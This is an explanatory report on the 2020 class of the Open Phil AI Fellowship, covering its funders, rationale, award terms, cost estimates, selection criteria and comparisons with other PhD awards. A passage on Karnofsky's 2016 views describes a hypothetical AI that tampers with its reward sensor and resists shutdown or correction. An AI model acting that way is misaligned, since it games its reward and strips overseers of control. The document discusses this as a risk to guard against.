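# The 2020 Class of the Open Philanthropy AI Fellowship: Announcement, Award Terms and Selection

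## The May 2020 announcement and the ten students

The Open Phil AI Fellowship paid for PhD study in artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning. Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker, ran the programme and named a new class of fellows each spring from 2018 to 2022. The third class, announced in May 2020, had ten students at six universities in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $2.3 million on them over five years.

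### The funders and their view of AI

Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from one couple, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and later the software company Asana (Coefficient Giving, *Dustin Moskovitz*). He and Tuna give through Good Ventures, a foundation they started together, which has no staff of its own. In an interview with Stanford University's centre on philanthropy (Stanford PACS, *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*), Tuna recalled that instead of hiring staff, the couple joined with the charity evaluator GiveWell to create a separate project that would research causes and recommend grants. That project became Open Philanthropy, which has been independent since June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). This is why Open Philanthropy "recommended" the fellowship grants and Good Ventures lists them among its own. In November 2025 Open Philanthropy changed its name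 to Coefficient Giving. By its own count, it had by then helped the couple give away more than $4 billion (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

Open Philanthropy made the risks of advanced AI a major priority in 2016, and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder and former chief executive, explained why in two posts that May. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, introduced the term "transformative AI" for AI that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. A system could qualify by being able to do most of the world's paid jobs, or to do a scientist's work unaided in developing a world-changing technology, even if it did not resemble a human mind. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, but he was highly confident only that it was at least 1%. He also conceded that his view was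 unlikely to persuade a sceptic because it relied on so many undocumented conversations.

In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky expected the technology's effects to be mostly good, and listed better medical diagnosis, fewer traffic accidents and faster science among the likely gains. He worried about misuse, for instance by authoritarians or terrorists who gained control of a very powerful technology, and about accidents, in which a capable system pursues the goal its programmers wrote down rather than the one they intended. His example of an accident was a system that learns by maximising a numerical reward, such as the score in a video game. A clever enough version could alter its reward sensor to always report the maximum, then keep people from shutting it down or changing it back. Karnofsky did not think a global catastrophe of this kind was very likely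 and called much of his reasoning highly debatable, but he argued that the risk mattered because the stakes were so large.

The case for paying students comes from the same post. Karnofsky saw a large field of machine learning, a few organisations concerned with the risks, and little overlap between their people. He wanted leading machine learning researchers to take leading roles in thinking about the risks, but believed that their field gave them little incentive to do so. He argued that having more technically trained people think about the problem could prove important later, even if their early work did not, and he thought philanthropy was good at giving a growing field slow, steady support. Daniel Dewey, one of the two staff members who examined the 2020 grant, was more guarded in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*. He granted that field growth was "not a sure thing" as a strategy,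 but it at least gave the funder something to measure.

A fellowship suits this purpose because it pays the student rather than funding an adviser's project, which gives the student some freedom to choose what to work on. PhD students in American computer science departments commonly live on wages from teaching or from an adviser's research grant, and the grant tends to come with the adviser's project. The degree takes around five years, and this fellowship covered a stipend, tuition and fees, and some research costs through the fifth year, according to *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, an entry in Rutgers GradFund's guide to graduate funding.

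### What the grant page announced

Open Philanthropy announced the class on a page in its public grants database. Most of the page consists of short biographies of the ten students. Open Philanthropy estimated the cost at approximately $2,300,000 over five years and warned that the figure might change as costs became final, because future tuition charges and exchange rates were unknown. The figure is still $2,300,000 in the database's list of all five classes, Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, and in Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, which dates the award to May 2020, so either the estimate was accurate or nobody updated it.

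Catherine Olsson and Daniel Dewey were the grant investigators, the staff members responsible for examining the grant before Open Philanthropy recommended it. They reviewed the page but did not write it.

According to the page, Open Philanthropy wanted to support a small group of promising researchers, chosen from more than 380 applicants, and to build a community among them with "a culture of trust, debate, excitement, and intellectual excellence". To that end, it planned gatherings once or twice a year where fellows could get to know one another, learn about each other's work and meet other researchers with similar interests.

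Open Philanthropy gave the fellows a "broad mandate" to think through which kinds of research would be most valuable, share ideas with like-minded students and professors, and then act in whatever way they thought most likely to improve the outcomes of progress in AI. The page names no required topic or deliverable. As written, the mandate would even have allowed a fellow to leave their current project, or research altogether, if they concluded that something else would be more useful. UCSB GradPost's *The Open Phil AI Fellowship Now Accepting Applications* (2020) reprinted the call for the next round of applicants that October, and it offers the same broad mandate. The arrangement relies heavily on the judgement of people at the start of their careers, and because no particular result was due, it leaves the funder without an obvious way to measure success.

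### The fellows and their research in 2020

The table condenses the biographies as they stood at the time of the award.

| Fellow | University | Advisers | Research as described in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Tamkin | Stanford | Noah Goodman | Understanding and guiding systems that learn general-purpose representations of the world from unlabelled data |
| Clare Lyle | Oxford | Yarin Gal, Marta Kwiatkowska | Theory of how modern machine learning methods generalise, and algorithms that draw on it |
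| Cody Coleman | Stanford | Matei Zaharia, Peter Bailis | Cutting the cost of producing state-of-the-art models; benchmarks of hardware and software performance |
| Dami Choi | Toronto | David Duvenaud, Chris Maddison | Making the training of neural networks faster, more reliable and easier to interpret |
| Dan Hendrycks | UC Berkeley | Jacob Steinhardt, Dawn Song | Components of safe AI; performance in unforeseen situations; tests of alignment with human values |
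| Ethan Perez | New York University | Kyunghyun Cho, Douwe Kiela | Learning algorithms that could in the long term answer questions people cannot |
| Frances Ding | UC Berkeley | Jacob Steinhardt, Moritz Hardt | Reliable systems with fair social effects; algorithms for changing environments and adaptive behaviour |
| Leqi Liu | Carnegie Mellon | Zachary Lipton | Inferring people's preferences from their behaviour; bringing social science into the design of algorithms |
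| Peter Henderson | Stanford | Dan Jurafsky | Robust decision-making grounded in causal inference, especially in language; evaluation methods; law and governance |
| Stanislav Fort | Stanford | Surya Ganguli | Scientific understanding of deep learning; applications in the physical sciences |

Four of the ten students were at Stanford and two were at Berkeley. Choi and Fort had each spent a year as a Google AI Resident, and Tamkin and Perez had also worked at Google. Ding's first degree was in biology and Fort's was in physics.

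Only Hendrycks's biography mentions safe AI or alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably try to do what their designers intend. Some of the other projects are closely related to the technical problems that Karnofsky listed in 2016 as relevant to accidents. Liu's attempt to infer preferences from behaviour is part of what Karnofsky called value learning, and her adviser's group at Carnegie Mellon, the ACMI Lab, reported that her award was for work on systems "better aligned with human preferences". Ding's interest in changing environments relates to Karnofsky's concern about systems that fail when their surroundings change. Lyle studied generalisation, which is how well a model handles examples it did not see in training, and explaining reliability requires a theory of generalisation.

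Other projects were less closely related to safety, so the ten awards did not all fund safety work. Coleman worked on selecting small, informative subsets of data so that models take less computation to train, and part of Choi's research aimed to speed up training. More efficient training helps everyone who builds models, whether or not they are careful about safety. Fort's applications of machine learning ranged from X-ray astronomy to quantum computing.

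Jacob Steinhardt advised both Berkeley fellows. In 2016, Karnofsky had named him as one of three friends who were the technical advisers he consulted most about the prospects of transformative AI. The grant page lists only Olsson and Dewey as investigators and mentions no role for Steinhardt in the selection.

Hendrycks, then in the second year of his PhD, wanted to break AI safety into problems concrete enough to work on. One was how models perform on inputs unlike those they trained on. Another was whether models have any grasp of human values. Three months after the announcement, *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns et al., 2020) presented a test of this. Its dataset, ETHICS, holds more than 130,000 examples on justice, virtue, duty, well-being and commonsense morality. In one task, one person asks another to walk a dog, and the model must judge whether an excuse, such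 as that the dog had its walk half an hour ago, is reasonable. Online workers wrote most of the scenarios and other workers relabelled them. The researchers discarded those on which people disagreed, so the test leaves out dilemmas. The language models of 2020 had "low but promising" scores. The judgements came from English speakers in the United States, Canada and Great Britain. A model that can predict these judgements won't necessarily act on them.

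Perez started from a limit of supervised learning, the standard method of training a system on examples that people have already answered. The method cannot teach a system to answer questions that no person can answer, because nobody can supply the examples. In an undated Future of Life Institute profile, *Ethan Perez*, he said he aimed to train AI to produce statements that are new and true, whereas current systems produce statements that resemble human ones.

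One possible approach is to split a hard question into easier ones. To find out what profession H. L. Mencken and Albert Camus shared, a system can ask about each man separately and compare the answers. In *Unsupervised Question Decomposition for Question Answering*, Perez, Lewis and colleagues (2020) taught a model to split questions without human-written examples. They gathered some ten million simple questions, most of them from the web, and matched each hard question with two simple ones that resembled it but differed from each other. The model learned to write sub-questions from these rough matches. An existing system answered the sub-questions, and another model combined the answers. On HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions need facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs, the score for word overlap with the correct answer rose from 77.0 to 80.1, and it rose by 10 and 11 points on two more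 difficult versions. People can answer every question in HotpotQA, so the experiment supports the method but does not test it on questions people cannot answer. Both papers acknowledge a fellowship from the US National Science Foundation as well as the one from Open Philanthropy.

### How others reported the class

Eight of the ten fellows were at universities in the United States, while Lyle was at Oxford and Choi at Toronto. *Clare Lyle named as Open Phil AI Fellow*, the award notice from Oxford's Department of Computer Science, refers to ten researchers "around the world" and identifies Lyle as the only one at a UK university.

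Karnofsky gave the class one sentence in *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021*, without naming the students or giving the cost. It came after the year's other highlights in AI, which were support for two research centres and a set of grants on adversarial robustness, a model's ability to withstand inputs designed to fool it. Open Philanthropy recommended more than $200 million in grants that year, and the fellowship class made up about 1% of that. The same review reports that Open Philanthropy had temporarily given its impact evaluation work a lower priority and did not expect significant progress on it in 2021.

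## What the award paid and who could apply

Open Philanthropy paid each fellow a stipend of $40,000 a year, plus $10,000 a year for research costs, and covered tuition and fees. Support normally ran to the end of the fifth year of the PhD, so students who won the award earlier in the degree received more in total.

The grant page for the 2020 class gives the total cost but none of these terms, which come from the call for applications that Open Philanthropy opened in autumn 2019. Clark (2019) relayed that call on 30 September in *Import AI*, a newsletter on AI research, and Rutgers GradFund lists the same sums and the same October 2019 deadline. The UCSB GradPost notice a year later was for the class of 2021. In October 2021, Asya Bergal posted the call for the class of 2022 to the Women in Machine Learning mailing list, in almost the same words as the 2019 call.

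| Term | Class of 2020 (Clark; Rutgers GradFund) | Class of 2021 (UCSB GradPost) | Class of 2022 (Bergal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly stipend | $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Yearly research money | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Tuition and fees | Included | Included | Included |
| Duration | Up to five years (Clark); through the fifth year of the PhD (Rutgers GradFund) | From the year of selection to the end of the fifth year of the PhD | Up to five years |
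| Renewal after that | Possible | No mention | Possible |
| Incoming PhD students | Eligible | No mention | Eligible |
| Students with other funding | Welcome | No mention | Welcome |
| Research topic | Any area of AI or ML | Any topic within AI | AI or ML |
| Country | US and international students | Any country | No mention |

The stipend stayed at $40,000 a year for all three rounds. The $50,000 a year in Clark's headline included $10,000 for travel, equipment and other research expenses.

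### What $2.3 million bought

The estimated $2.3 million averages $230,000 for each of the ten fellows. Five years of stipend and research money cost $250,000 per student before tuition. If every fellow received the full amounts, the budget must have covered an average of fewer than five years of support per fellow.

The likely reason is that the fellows had already used up part of their five years. Hendrycks was in his second year when Open Philanthropy announced the class, so he had three years left after that, which come to $150,000 at $50,000 a year, plus tuition. Open Philanthropy described all ten fellows as already doing a PhD, so if payments began the following autumn, none of them had more than four years left.

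The next table shows how much of an average $230,000 would remain for tuition, depending on how many years a fellow had left.

| Years left | Stipend and research money | Remainder for tuition | Remainder per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $250,000 | None ($20,000 short) | None |
| 4 | $200,000 | $30,000 | $7,500 |
| 3 | $150,000 | $80,000 | about $26,700 |
| 2 | $100,000 | $130,000 | $65,000 |

Tuition can also be used to estimate how long the award would last. If T is the yearly cost of tuition and fees, $230,000 covers 230,000 ÷ (50,000 + T) years. Under the autumn 2019 terms of its *Graduate Research Fellowship Program*, the US National Science Foundation gave a fellow's university $12,000 a year towards tuition and required the university to absorb the rest. If universities had charged Open Philanthropy only that much, $230,000 would have lasted 3.7 years. With tuition at an illustrative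 $30,000, it would have lasted 2.9 years. An average of roughly three to three and a half years seems reasonable, although individual fellows could have been well above or below it.

The call offered "up to 5 years of PhD support", which could mean five years from selection or, as in the Rutgers GradFund wording, support until the end of the fifth year of the degree. The budget fits the Rutgers wording much better. Five years from selection would have funded Hendrycks into a seventh year, and ten fellows on those terms would have cost $2.5 million before tuition, more than the whole estimate.

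Some doctorates take less than five years. Lyle finished her first degree in 2018, and in her Oxford thesis, *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022), she thanked her supervisors for their guidance over "almost four years". If she started in autumn 2018, she had about two years left when she won the award, which would have paid her about $100,000 in stipend and research money over that time. A budget that included a fifth year would have been too high. Open Philanthropy has not published what it eventually spent on each fellow.

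This assumes that payments began in autumn 2020 and that the total covers only the fellows' own support, not the gatherings Open Philanthropy planned for them. The grant page lists a year of study only for Hendrycks. The tuition bills are unknown, and it is also unclear whether the stipends for the fellows at Oxford and Toronto were fixed in dollars.

### Fellows with other scholarships

Other scholarships are the largest unknown in the estimate, because at least three of the ten fellows had one. Lyle was at Oxford as a Rhodes Scholar, and Hendrycks and Perez had NSF fellowships. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021) still acknowledged Perez's NSF fellowship a year after the announcement.

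In the 2019 call, Open Philanthropy invited students with existing funding to apply if they found the programme's "mission and community" appealing. Someone with a full scholarship might have applied mainly for the research money and the company of the other fellows. Open Philanthropy did not specify in the call whether such a student would receive the whole $40,000 on top of their existing award, or only the difference.

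The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation involving AI systems, tops up its PhD fellows' existing funding to $40,000, so a student with a $25,000 stipend receives $15,000. Under a similar rule, Open Philanthropy would have paid $6,000 a year to a student drawing NSF's $34,000 stipend. It would have saved at most $204,000 over three years for Hendrycks and Perez together, or about 9% of the class's budget. It might have saved nothing, since NSF pays for only three years and either student could have used some of them before 2020.

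Open Philanthropy later shared costs with another funder at least once. Some members of the 2022 class also held awards from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, and the two organizations split those fellows' funding equally. That arrangement came two years after the 2020 award and is weak evidence of how Open Philanthropy treated a Rhodes or NSF scholarship.

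### Eligibility and renewal

The 2019 call was open to students in any area of AI or machine learning if they were interested in making the technology's long-term, large-scale effects a focus of their work. Applicants did not need to be working on safety already. Open Philanthropy particularly encouraged women and minorities to apply.

Rutgers GradFund lists the award as open to both US and international students, and fellows did not have to study in the United States, since some were at Oxford and Toronto. UCSB GradPost describes the following year's call as open to "full time Ph.D. students in any country", but neither account of the 2019 terms mentions a full-time requirement. GradFund's description restricts the fellowship to PhD students, so its tags for MBA and physical therapy students were probably added by default.

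Students who had a PhD place but had not yet started could apply for the 2020 class, although none of the ten winners was an incoming student. The next year, Open Philanthropy chose one, Collin Burns, who had worked with Hendrycks on the ETHICS test. Incoming students cost the most to support, at $250,000 plus tuition for the full five years.

Fellowships could be renewed for "subsequent years" under the 2019 call, which set no criteria for renewal and promised no particular length. Renewal would have mattered most to students whose degrees ran into a sixth year. The 2022 class included a fifth-year student, who would have had little or no support left under the normal rule, so by then, at least, Open Philanthropy evidently did not treat the fifth year as a strict cut-off for applicants.

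### Comparison with other PhD awards

NSF's Graduate Research Fellowship, one of the main awards for PhD students in American science and engineering, took applications in autumn 2019 at almost the same time as the Open Philanthropy AI Fellowship.

| | Open Phil AI Fellowship, class of 2020 | NSF fellowship, autumn 2019 round |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly stipend | $40,000 | $34,000 |
| Yearly research money | $10,000 | None in the standard award |
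| Tuition | Paid by the funder | $12,000 a year from NSF; the university absorbs the rest |
| Duration | To the end of the fifth year of the PhD | Three years of support, usable over five |
| Average cost per fellow | $230,000 | $138,000 |
| Number of awards | 10 | About 1,600 a year |

An Open Philanthropy fellow had $6,000 a year more to live on than an NSF fellow, or about 18% more. The difference in cost per fellow was much larger, partly because Open Philanthropy had to pay tuition that universities waived for NSF fellows.

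NSF's eligibility rules were stricter than Open Philanthropy's. Applicants had to be US citizens, nationals or permanent residents and had to study at an American institution, which ruled out anyone doing a doctorate at Oxford or Toronto. Graduate students could apply only once, in their first year or at the beginning of their second, while Open Philanthropy set no such limit. But NSF covered most fields of science and engineering and made 160 times as many awards. Its fellows had to submit annual activity reports.

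NSF has since raised its stipend, but not to Open Philanthropy's 2020 level. In its autumn 2026 application round, NSF offered $37,000 to the student and $16,000 to the university, and no longer accepted applications from second-year students.

AI companies have offered far more. OpenAI later created a one-year fellowship for graduate students worth $150,000, split equally between a stipend and funding for computing and research. The $75,000 for research was more than an Open Phil fellow could receive for that purpose in five years. OpenAI hoped to continue the programme but guaranteed only one year.

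The Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship has the terms closest to Open Philanthropy's. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships*, it provides $40,000 a year at universities in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, a $10,000 research fund, and tuition and fees for five years. Oregon State University's funding notice, *AI Existential Safety PhD Fellowship 2026*, describes the $40,000 as a maximum, with the institute paying whatever stipend the student's department sets up to that amount.

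The institute sets conditions that the calls for the Open Phil award did not. Its fellows must plan to work on AI existential safety, which means preventing catastrophes that would permanently destroy humanity's potential. Research that makes AI systems more capable in general qualifies only as part of a coherent plan for reducing that risk, so Choi's work on faster training might have needed further justification. Current PhD students are eligible only if they would otherwise lack funding for such research, whereas Open Philanthropy welcomed applicants who already had funding. Buterin fellows must also agree to give half their pay to charity if, within two years of finishing, they join a company that is racing to build human-level AI and does not push for strong, binding regulation. The institute names Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI among those companies.

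The Buterin fellowship is not currently open to new applicants. Its last deadline was in November 2025. On its *Fellowships* page, the Future of Life Institute announces that it is pausing all its fellowship programmes in autumn 2026 while it reconsiders their direction, and it gives no date for their return.

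## How the ten were chosen from more than 380 applicants

Open Philanthropy took six to seven months to choose the class of 2020, from the application deadline in late October 2019 to the award in May 2020. It published the four qualities it looked for. Much of the process is unknown, because neither its grant page nor the surviving notices of the call mention interviews, outside reviewers or a scoring system.

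### From the call to the award

Applications were open by 30 September 2019, when Clark shared the call in his newsletter. Open Philanthropy (2019) mentioned it in a quarterly email to subscribers on 10 October. Rutgers GradFund gives the deadline as 25 October, 15 days after that email.

Applicants probably needed letters of recommendation, though letters are on record only for the class of 2022. Bergal's October 2021 call for that class gave referees one week longer than applicants. The 2019 call had almost the same terms, and if it had the same rule, letters were due by 1 November 2019.

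More than 380 students applied, so fewer than 3% succeeded. That was a lot of applications for the staff available. At 20 minutes each, one person would have needed about 127 hours, or more than three working weeks, to read them all once. *New roles on my team*, a 2023 post by a later head of Open Philanthropy's grantmaking in technical AI safety, gives a short history of the team. Daniel Dewey led the programme at first, and Catherine Olsson had joined by about 2019. By 2020 or 2021, Nick Beckstead was managing Dewey, Olsson and Asya Bergal, who worked half-time on the team.

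Olsson and Dewey were the grant investigators for the 2020 class, while Dewey alone had that role for the 2019 and 2021 classes. Since there were only two of them and they had other grants to handle, they probably rejected most applicants after a quick first reading and then looked closely at a shortlist, though nothing published confirms this.

Open Philanthropy also had technical advisers, who were machine learning researchers at OpenAI, Google Brain and Stanford, according to a later version of the programme's page. They suggested research topics to applicants. It is unclear whether they also read applications. If they did, it would matter because four of the ten winners were at Stanford and four had spent time at Google.

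### The four criteria

Open Philanthropy said it chose the fellows for their academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning and desire to make the large-scale, long-term effects of AI central to their research. It used identical wording for the classes of 2019 and 2021, so this was evidently a standard description of the programme. It does not show how the investigators weighed these qualities against each other in 2020.

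Academic excellence is the easiest of the four to document. An applicant could point to grades, prizes, published papers and earlier scholarships. Lyle was a Rhodes Scholar, for instance, and Rice University's engineering department had named Perez its outstanding senior. An applicant could show technical knowledge through papers, software or research experience outside the university. Coleman had worked on DAWNBench and MLPerf, two benchmarks of machine learning systems, and Choi had spent her year at Google studying optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model during training. These details come from biographies that Open Philanthropy published after it chose the fellows, and they don't show which achievements persuaded the investigators.

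Careful reasoning is hard to judge from a CV. A written research plan could show whether an applicant noticed the weak points in their own argument, and a referee could describe how they responded to criticism. Some research is also evidence of careful reasoning. Henderson wrote his master's thesis on reproducibility in deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error. Studying reproducibility requires close attention to whether a result is real.

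Applicants may not have known that careful reasoning counted. UCSB GradPost's notice of the following year's call lists academic excellence, technical knowledge and an interest in improving the outcomes of transformative AI, but not careful reasoning. Open Philanthropy included it again when announcing the four fellows chosen from that round's 397 applicants.

The remaining criterion is about what a student wants to work on in future, so someone with no record in the subject could still meet it. An applicant could explain how a current project might matter for much more capable systems, or describe a question they hoped to take up later. But applicants could also claim an interest they didn't have, especially with a $40,000 stipend on offer. The published biographies of Coleman and Fort don't mention the long-term effects of AI. If the investigators applied the criterion strictly to those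 two, they must have relied on application materials or conversations that remain private.

### The example topics

The programme's page gave applicants more detail about the research Open Philanthropy hoped to support. The stored version mentions Anthropic, an AI company founded in 2021, so it is later than the 2020 award. Students applying in 2019 may have seen a somewhat different list.

Open Philanthropy built the list around AI alignment. It imagined that developers would create very powerful systems using the general methods most common at the time, considered how those methods might fail to produce aligned systems, and then looked for research that could reduce the problem. Many of the topics fell into three categories.

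Reward learning deals with goals that are too complicated to write down. Developers usually train a system to do well on a precise measure, such as the score in an Atari game. That works when the measure captures everything they want. Open Philanthropy's example of a bad measure was the amount of money in a bank account, which a very capable system might try to maximise by committing crimes. Researchers look for ways for a system to learn what people want, so nobody has to specify it completely.

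Reliability is how well a system behaves in situations unlike those in its training, or when given inputs designed to manipulate it. In either case, a system that performed well in training may perform arbitrarily badly. Open Philanthropy was especially concerned about failures that cause a system to learn the wrong objective, because the system might then pursue that objective competently.

Interpretability means making a trained model's inner workings understandable to people. It can support the other two kinds of research. For instance, if a system has learned its goal from examples, a person who could inspect that goal might be able to tell in advance whether it would lead to good behaviour. Interpretability could also help a supervisor see why a system made a decision.

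Open Philanthropy encouraged applications on topics outside its list, although the list gave a fair idea of what it found promising. It wrote that its basic aim was to let excellent researchers "think through for themselves" which work was most valuable, and it expected fellows to find promising directions that it had missed. It also warned that its suggested papers leaned towards recent work, deep learning and authors its staff had talked to.

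### A dispute over safety scholarships

Open Philanthropy called the ten students "promising machine learning researchers" and did not describe them as safety researchers. Olsson had made the same distinction in a discussion on the EA Forum, a website about effective altruism, the movement to find the most effective ways of doing good. The discussion began with a post called *AI safety scholarships look worth-funding (if other funding is sane)*, which a user identified only as anon-a published on 19 November 2019, less than four weeks after the fellowship deadline (EA Forum, 2019).

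The post argued that funders already supported several small groups of early-career safety researchers, including the Open Phil fellows and scholars at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It described the wider pool of PhD students interested in safety, which included these groups, as "not much weaker on average". If the groups deserved funding, so did a scholarship open to the whole pool. The post added that students with their own funding could negotiate better for a good supervisor, a good university and research freedom.

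In the post, the author proposed up to three scholarships a year and anticipated several objections. One was that students without funding might be those whom universities had judged less promising, so the author suggested limiting the awards to the top ten universities. Another was that evaluators would have to read about 100 applications a year. The author estimated that this would take little effort compared with the research that about three additional students could do over five years.

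Catherine Olsson replied to correct some claims, without setting out Open Philanthropy's whole case for the fellowship. She wrote that the fellows were "mostly not early-career 'AI safety' researchers". She also rejected the reasoning about averages, because a large group can be much weaker on average than a strong small group within it.

A simple calculation supports her. Suppose that 10 students have an average quality of 90 on some scale and another 370 have an average of 60. The average of all 380 is

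(10 × 90 + 370 × 60) ÷ 380 ≈ 60.8.

The strong students barely affect it. The larger group contains more talent in total, as the post claimed, but that is because it has more people. We can't infer much about a typical member from that total.

Anon-a replied that the justification for funding the Open Phil fellows must be "quite different" if they were not expected to do safety research, and so left them out of the comparison. In anon-a's view, safety-minded computer science students at universities ranked roughly 10th to 30th, such as Toronto, were comparable to the Oxford scholars and clearly not much weaker than the other people funders supported. This was an informal judgement, with no data on either group.

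In a reply to another commenter, anon-a made a better argument for the scholarships, which was that a funder should ask how much good it would do by supporting the next student who lacked money. On this view, the average candidate matters much less, because a funder that gives three awards can choose the three best candidates. The other commenter had doubted that money was the obstacle, arguing that good candidates rarely go without funding and that even a student with a scholarship usually has to work on something that interests the supervisor. That doubt applies to the Open Phil fellowship too, as at least three members of the 2020 class already held other scholarships.

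Olsson's remark does not quite support the conclusion anon-a drew from it, because it describes what most fellows were and leaves open what Open Philanthropy hoped they would become. Open Philanthropy's criteria required an interest in making AI's long-term impacts a central focus of research, so it evidently hoped that some machine learning researchers would move towards studying those impacts. This fits Karnofsky's wish in 2016 for leading researchers in the field to take the risks more seriously.

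The exchange is also limited evidence about the ten, because Open Philanthropy announced the 2020 class six months after the post. If Olsson replied promptly, she was describing the classes of 2018 and 2019.

### Sorting the ten by research area

The 2020 biographies are a rough test of whether her description held for the new class. The table sorts them into three groups: those that mention safety or alignment, those that describe work close to one of the three example topics, and those that describe machine learning research in general.

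| Fellow | Group | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks | Names safety or alignment | Components of safe AI; measuring alignment with human values |
| Liu | Close to an example topic | Reward learning: inferring preferences from behaviour |
| Ding | Close to an example topic | Reliability: algorithms for changing environments |
| Henderson | Close to an example topic | Reliability: robust decisions, and evaluation of whether systems will work as expected in use |
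| Choi | Close to an example topic | Reliability and interpretability, alongside faster training |
| Perez | General, borderline | Learning to answer questions that people cannot |
| Lyle | General, borderline | Theory of how models generalise |
| Tamkin | General, borderline | Understanding and guiding systems that learn general-purpose representations |
| Fort | General, borderline | Scientific understanding of deep learning |
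| Coleman | General | Making models cheaper to produce and easier to deploy |

On this reading, one fellow named safety or alignment, four worked on something close to an example topic, and five did general machine learning. The boundary between the last two groups is loose. Lyle's theory bears on reliability, and Tamkin and Fort both wanted to understand how models work, which is also the purpose of interpretability. Perez is the hardest to place because his work aimed at systems that can answer questions people cannot. People will also have trouble checking those answers, which is a serious difficulty in supervising systems more capable than their designers. His biography, however, describes the work as a problem in learning algorithms and does not mention such supervision.

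If all four borderline cases count as close to an example topic, the split becomes one, eight and one. Olsson's description fits the class either way, since nine of the ten did not present themselves as working on safety. But on this generous count, most of the class worked on questions that Open Philanthropy considered relevant to alignment, even where the students described them in other terms. A short biography is weak evidence about a person's motives, and some students may have cared about safety without mentioning it.

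### The 2018 AI Scholarships

Open Philanthropy had already funded students specifically to build up the safety field. In 2018 it recommended scholarships for two AI researchers, at an estimated cost of $159,000 over two years. It described the money as part of an effort to grow technical AI safety by supporting "value-aligned and qualified early-career researchers". It did not define "value-aligned", which people in effective altruism generally use to describe someone who shares the movement's goals.

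The scholarships paid for tuition, fees, living expenses and travel. They averaged just under $40,000 per student per year, about what an Open Phil fellow received as a stipend alone. Dewey was the grant investigator for both the scholarships and the fellowships in 2018. Open Philanthropy called the scholarships discretionary and did not say how many students applied, and it is unclear whether there was an open competition.

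Open Philanthropy wanted scholarship students who already shared its values and would help the safety field grow, whereas for the fellowship it wanted excellent machine learning researchers who were interested in AI's long-term effects, and let them decide how to pursue that interest. This could attract students who would never have applied for a safety scholarship, but it risked funding research that had little to do with safety.

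Open Philanthropy later reworded the fellowship's criteria to focus more on safety. The revised programme page, now on Coefficient Giving's website, lists an interest in research that would make advanced AI less likely to pose a global catastrophic risk, alongside the earlier criteria of academic excellence and technical knowledge. Under that wording, Coleman would have needed to explain how cheaper machine learning reduced the risk of a catastrophe, whereas in 2019 he could apply with an interest in any of AI's long-term impacts.

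## Comparison with the 2018 and 2019 classes

The 2020 class was larger and harder to get into than either of the previous two. Applications more than doubled in a year, while the number of fellows rose only from eight to ten. For each class, Open Philanthropy published the number of fellows, a minimum number of applicants and an estimated cost. The other figures in the table are derived from these and from the fellows' biographies.

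| | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellows | 7 | 8 | 10 |
| Applicants | More than 180 | More than 175 | More than 380 |
| Acceptance rate (at most) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 2.6% |
| Estimated cost over five years | $1,245,000 | $2,325,000 | $2,300,000 |
| Average cost per fellow | about $178,000 | about $291,000 | $230,000 |
| Universities | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Fellows studying outside the US | 3 | 1 | 2 |
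| Grant investigators | Dewey | Dewey | Olsson and Dewey |

Open Philanthropy would have funded about 17 students in 2020, for roughly $4 million, if it had accepted applicants at the 2019 rate. Instead, it spent slightly less than in 2019. It has not explained why so many more people applied. The lower acceptance rate doesn't show that the 2020 fellows were stronger, because the extra applicants may have had little chance of winning.

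### Why the cost per fellow varied

The average fellow cost 63% more in 2019 than in 2018, but this does not mean the 2019 award was more generous. Support normally ended with the fifth year of the PhD, so a class of newer students cost more on the same terms.

Suppose tuition is $30,000 a year and every class received the $50,000 a year in stipend and research money offered in the 2019 call. An incoming student with five years left costs 5 × $80,000 = $400,000. A second-year student with three years left after the award costs $240,000. In a class of eight, replacing one second-year student with one incoming student raises the average cost per student by $20,000.

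The biographies suggest that this explains part of the difference. In 2019, Open Philanthropy chose one incoming student, Siddharth Karamcheti, one first-year, Andrew Ilyas, and two second-year students. The 2018 class also had an incoming student, Michael Janner, but others were further along. Chris Maddison was already a research scientist at the AI company DeepMind while finishing his doctorate, and Felix Berkenkamp had completed his master's degree three years earlier. Most biographies don't give a year of study, so outsiders can't calculate the whole effect.

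Tuition and exchange rates also matter. Three of the seven 2018 fellows were at Oxford or ETH Zurich, where fees would have been in pounds or Swiss francs. European universities often charge much less than private American ones, which may have helped keep the 2018 average low.

The 2018 total is uncertain. Good Ventures lists the class at $1,135,000, an average of about $162,000 per fellow, which is $110,000 less in total than Open Philanthropy's figure. Both entries cover the same seven fellows and give the same month. Open Philanthropy may have raised its estimate once it knew the actual tuition bills, while the Good Ventures entry was left unchanged.

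### Universities and research areas

Stanford had one fellow in 2018, two in 2019 and four in 2020. Berkeley had one, three and two. Together they account for 13 of the 25 students in the first three classes. MIT had three fellows in the earlier classes but none in 2020, while New York University and Toronto were represented for the first time. The classes are so small that one or two decisions can produce such changes.

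The fellows' research covered a mix of topics from the start. In 2018, Open Philanthropy funded Aditi Raghunathan's work on making machine learning provably reliable when someone is trying to fool it, and Berkenkamp's on robots that learn without making dangerous mistakes. Ruth Fong studied the internal representations of neural networks. But the class also included Noam Brown, who helped create the first AI to beat top human players at no-limit poker (Libratus), and Jon Gauthier, who built models of how people learn language.

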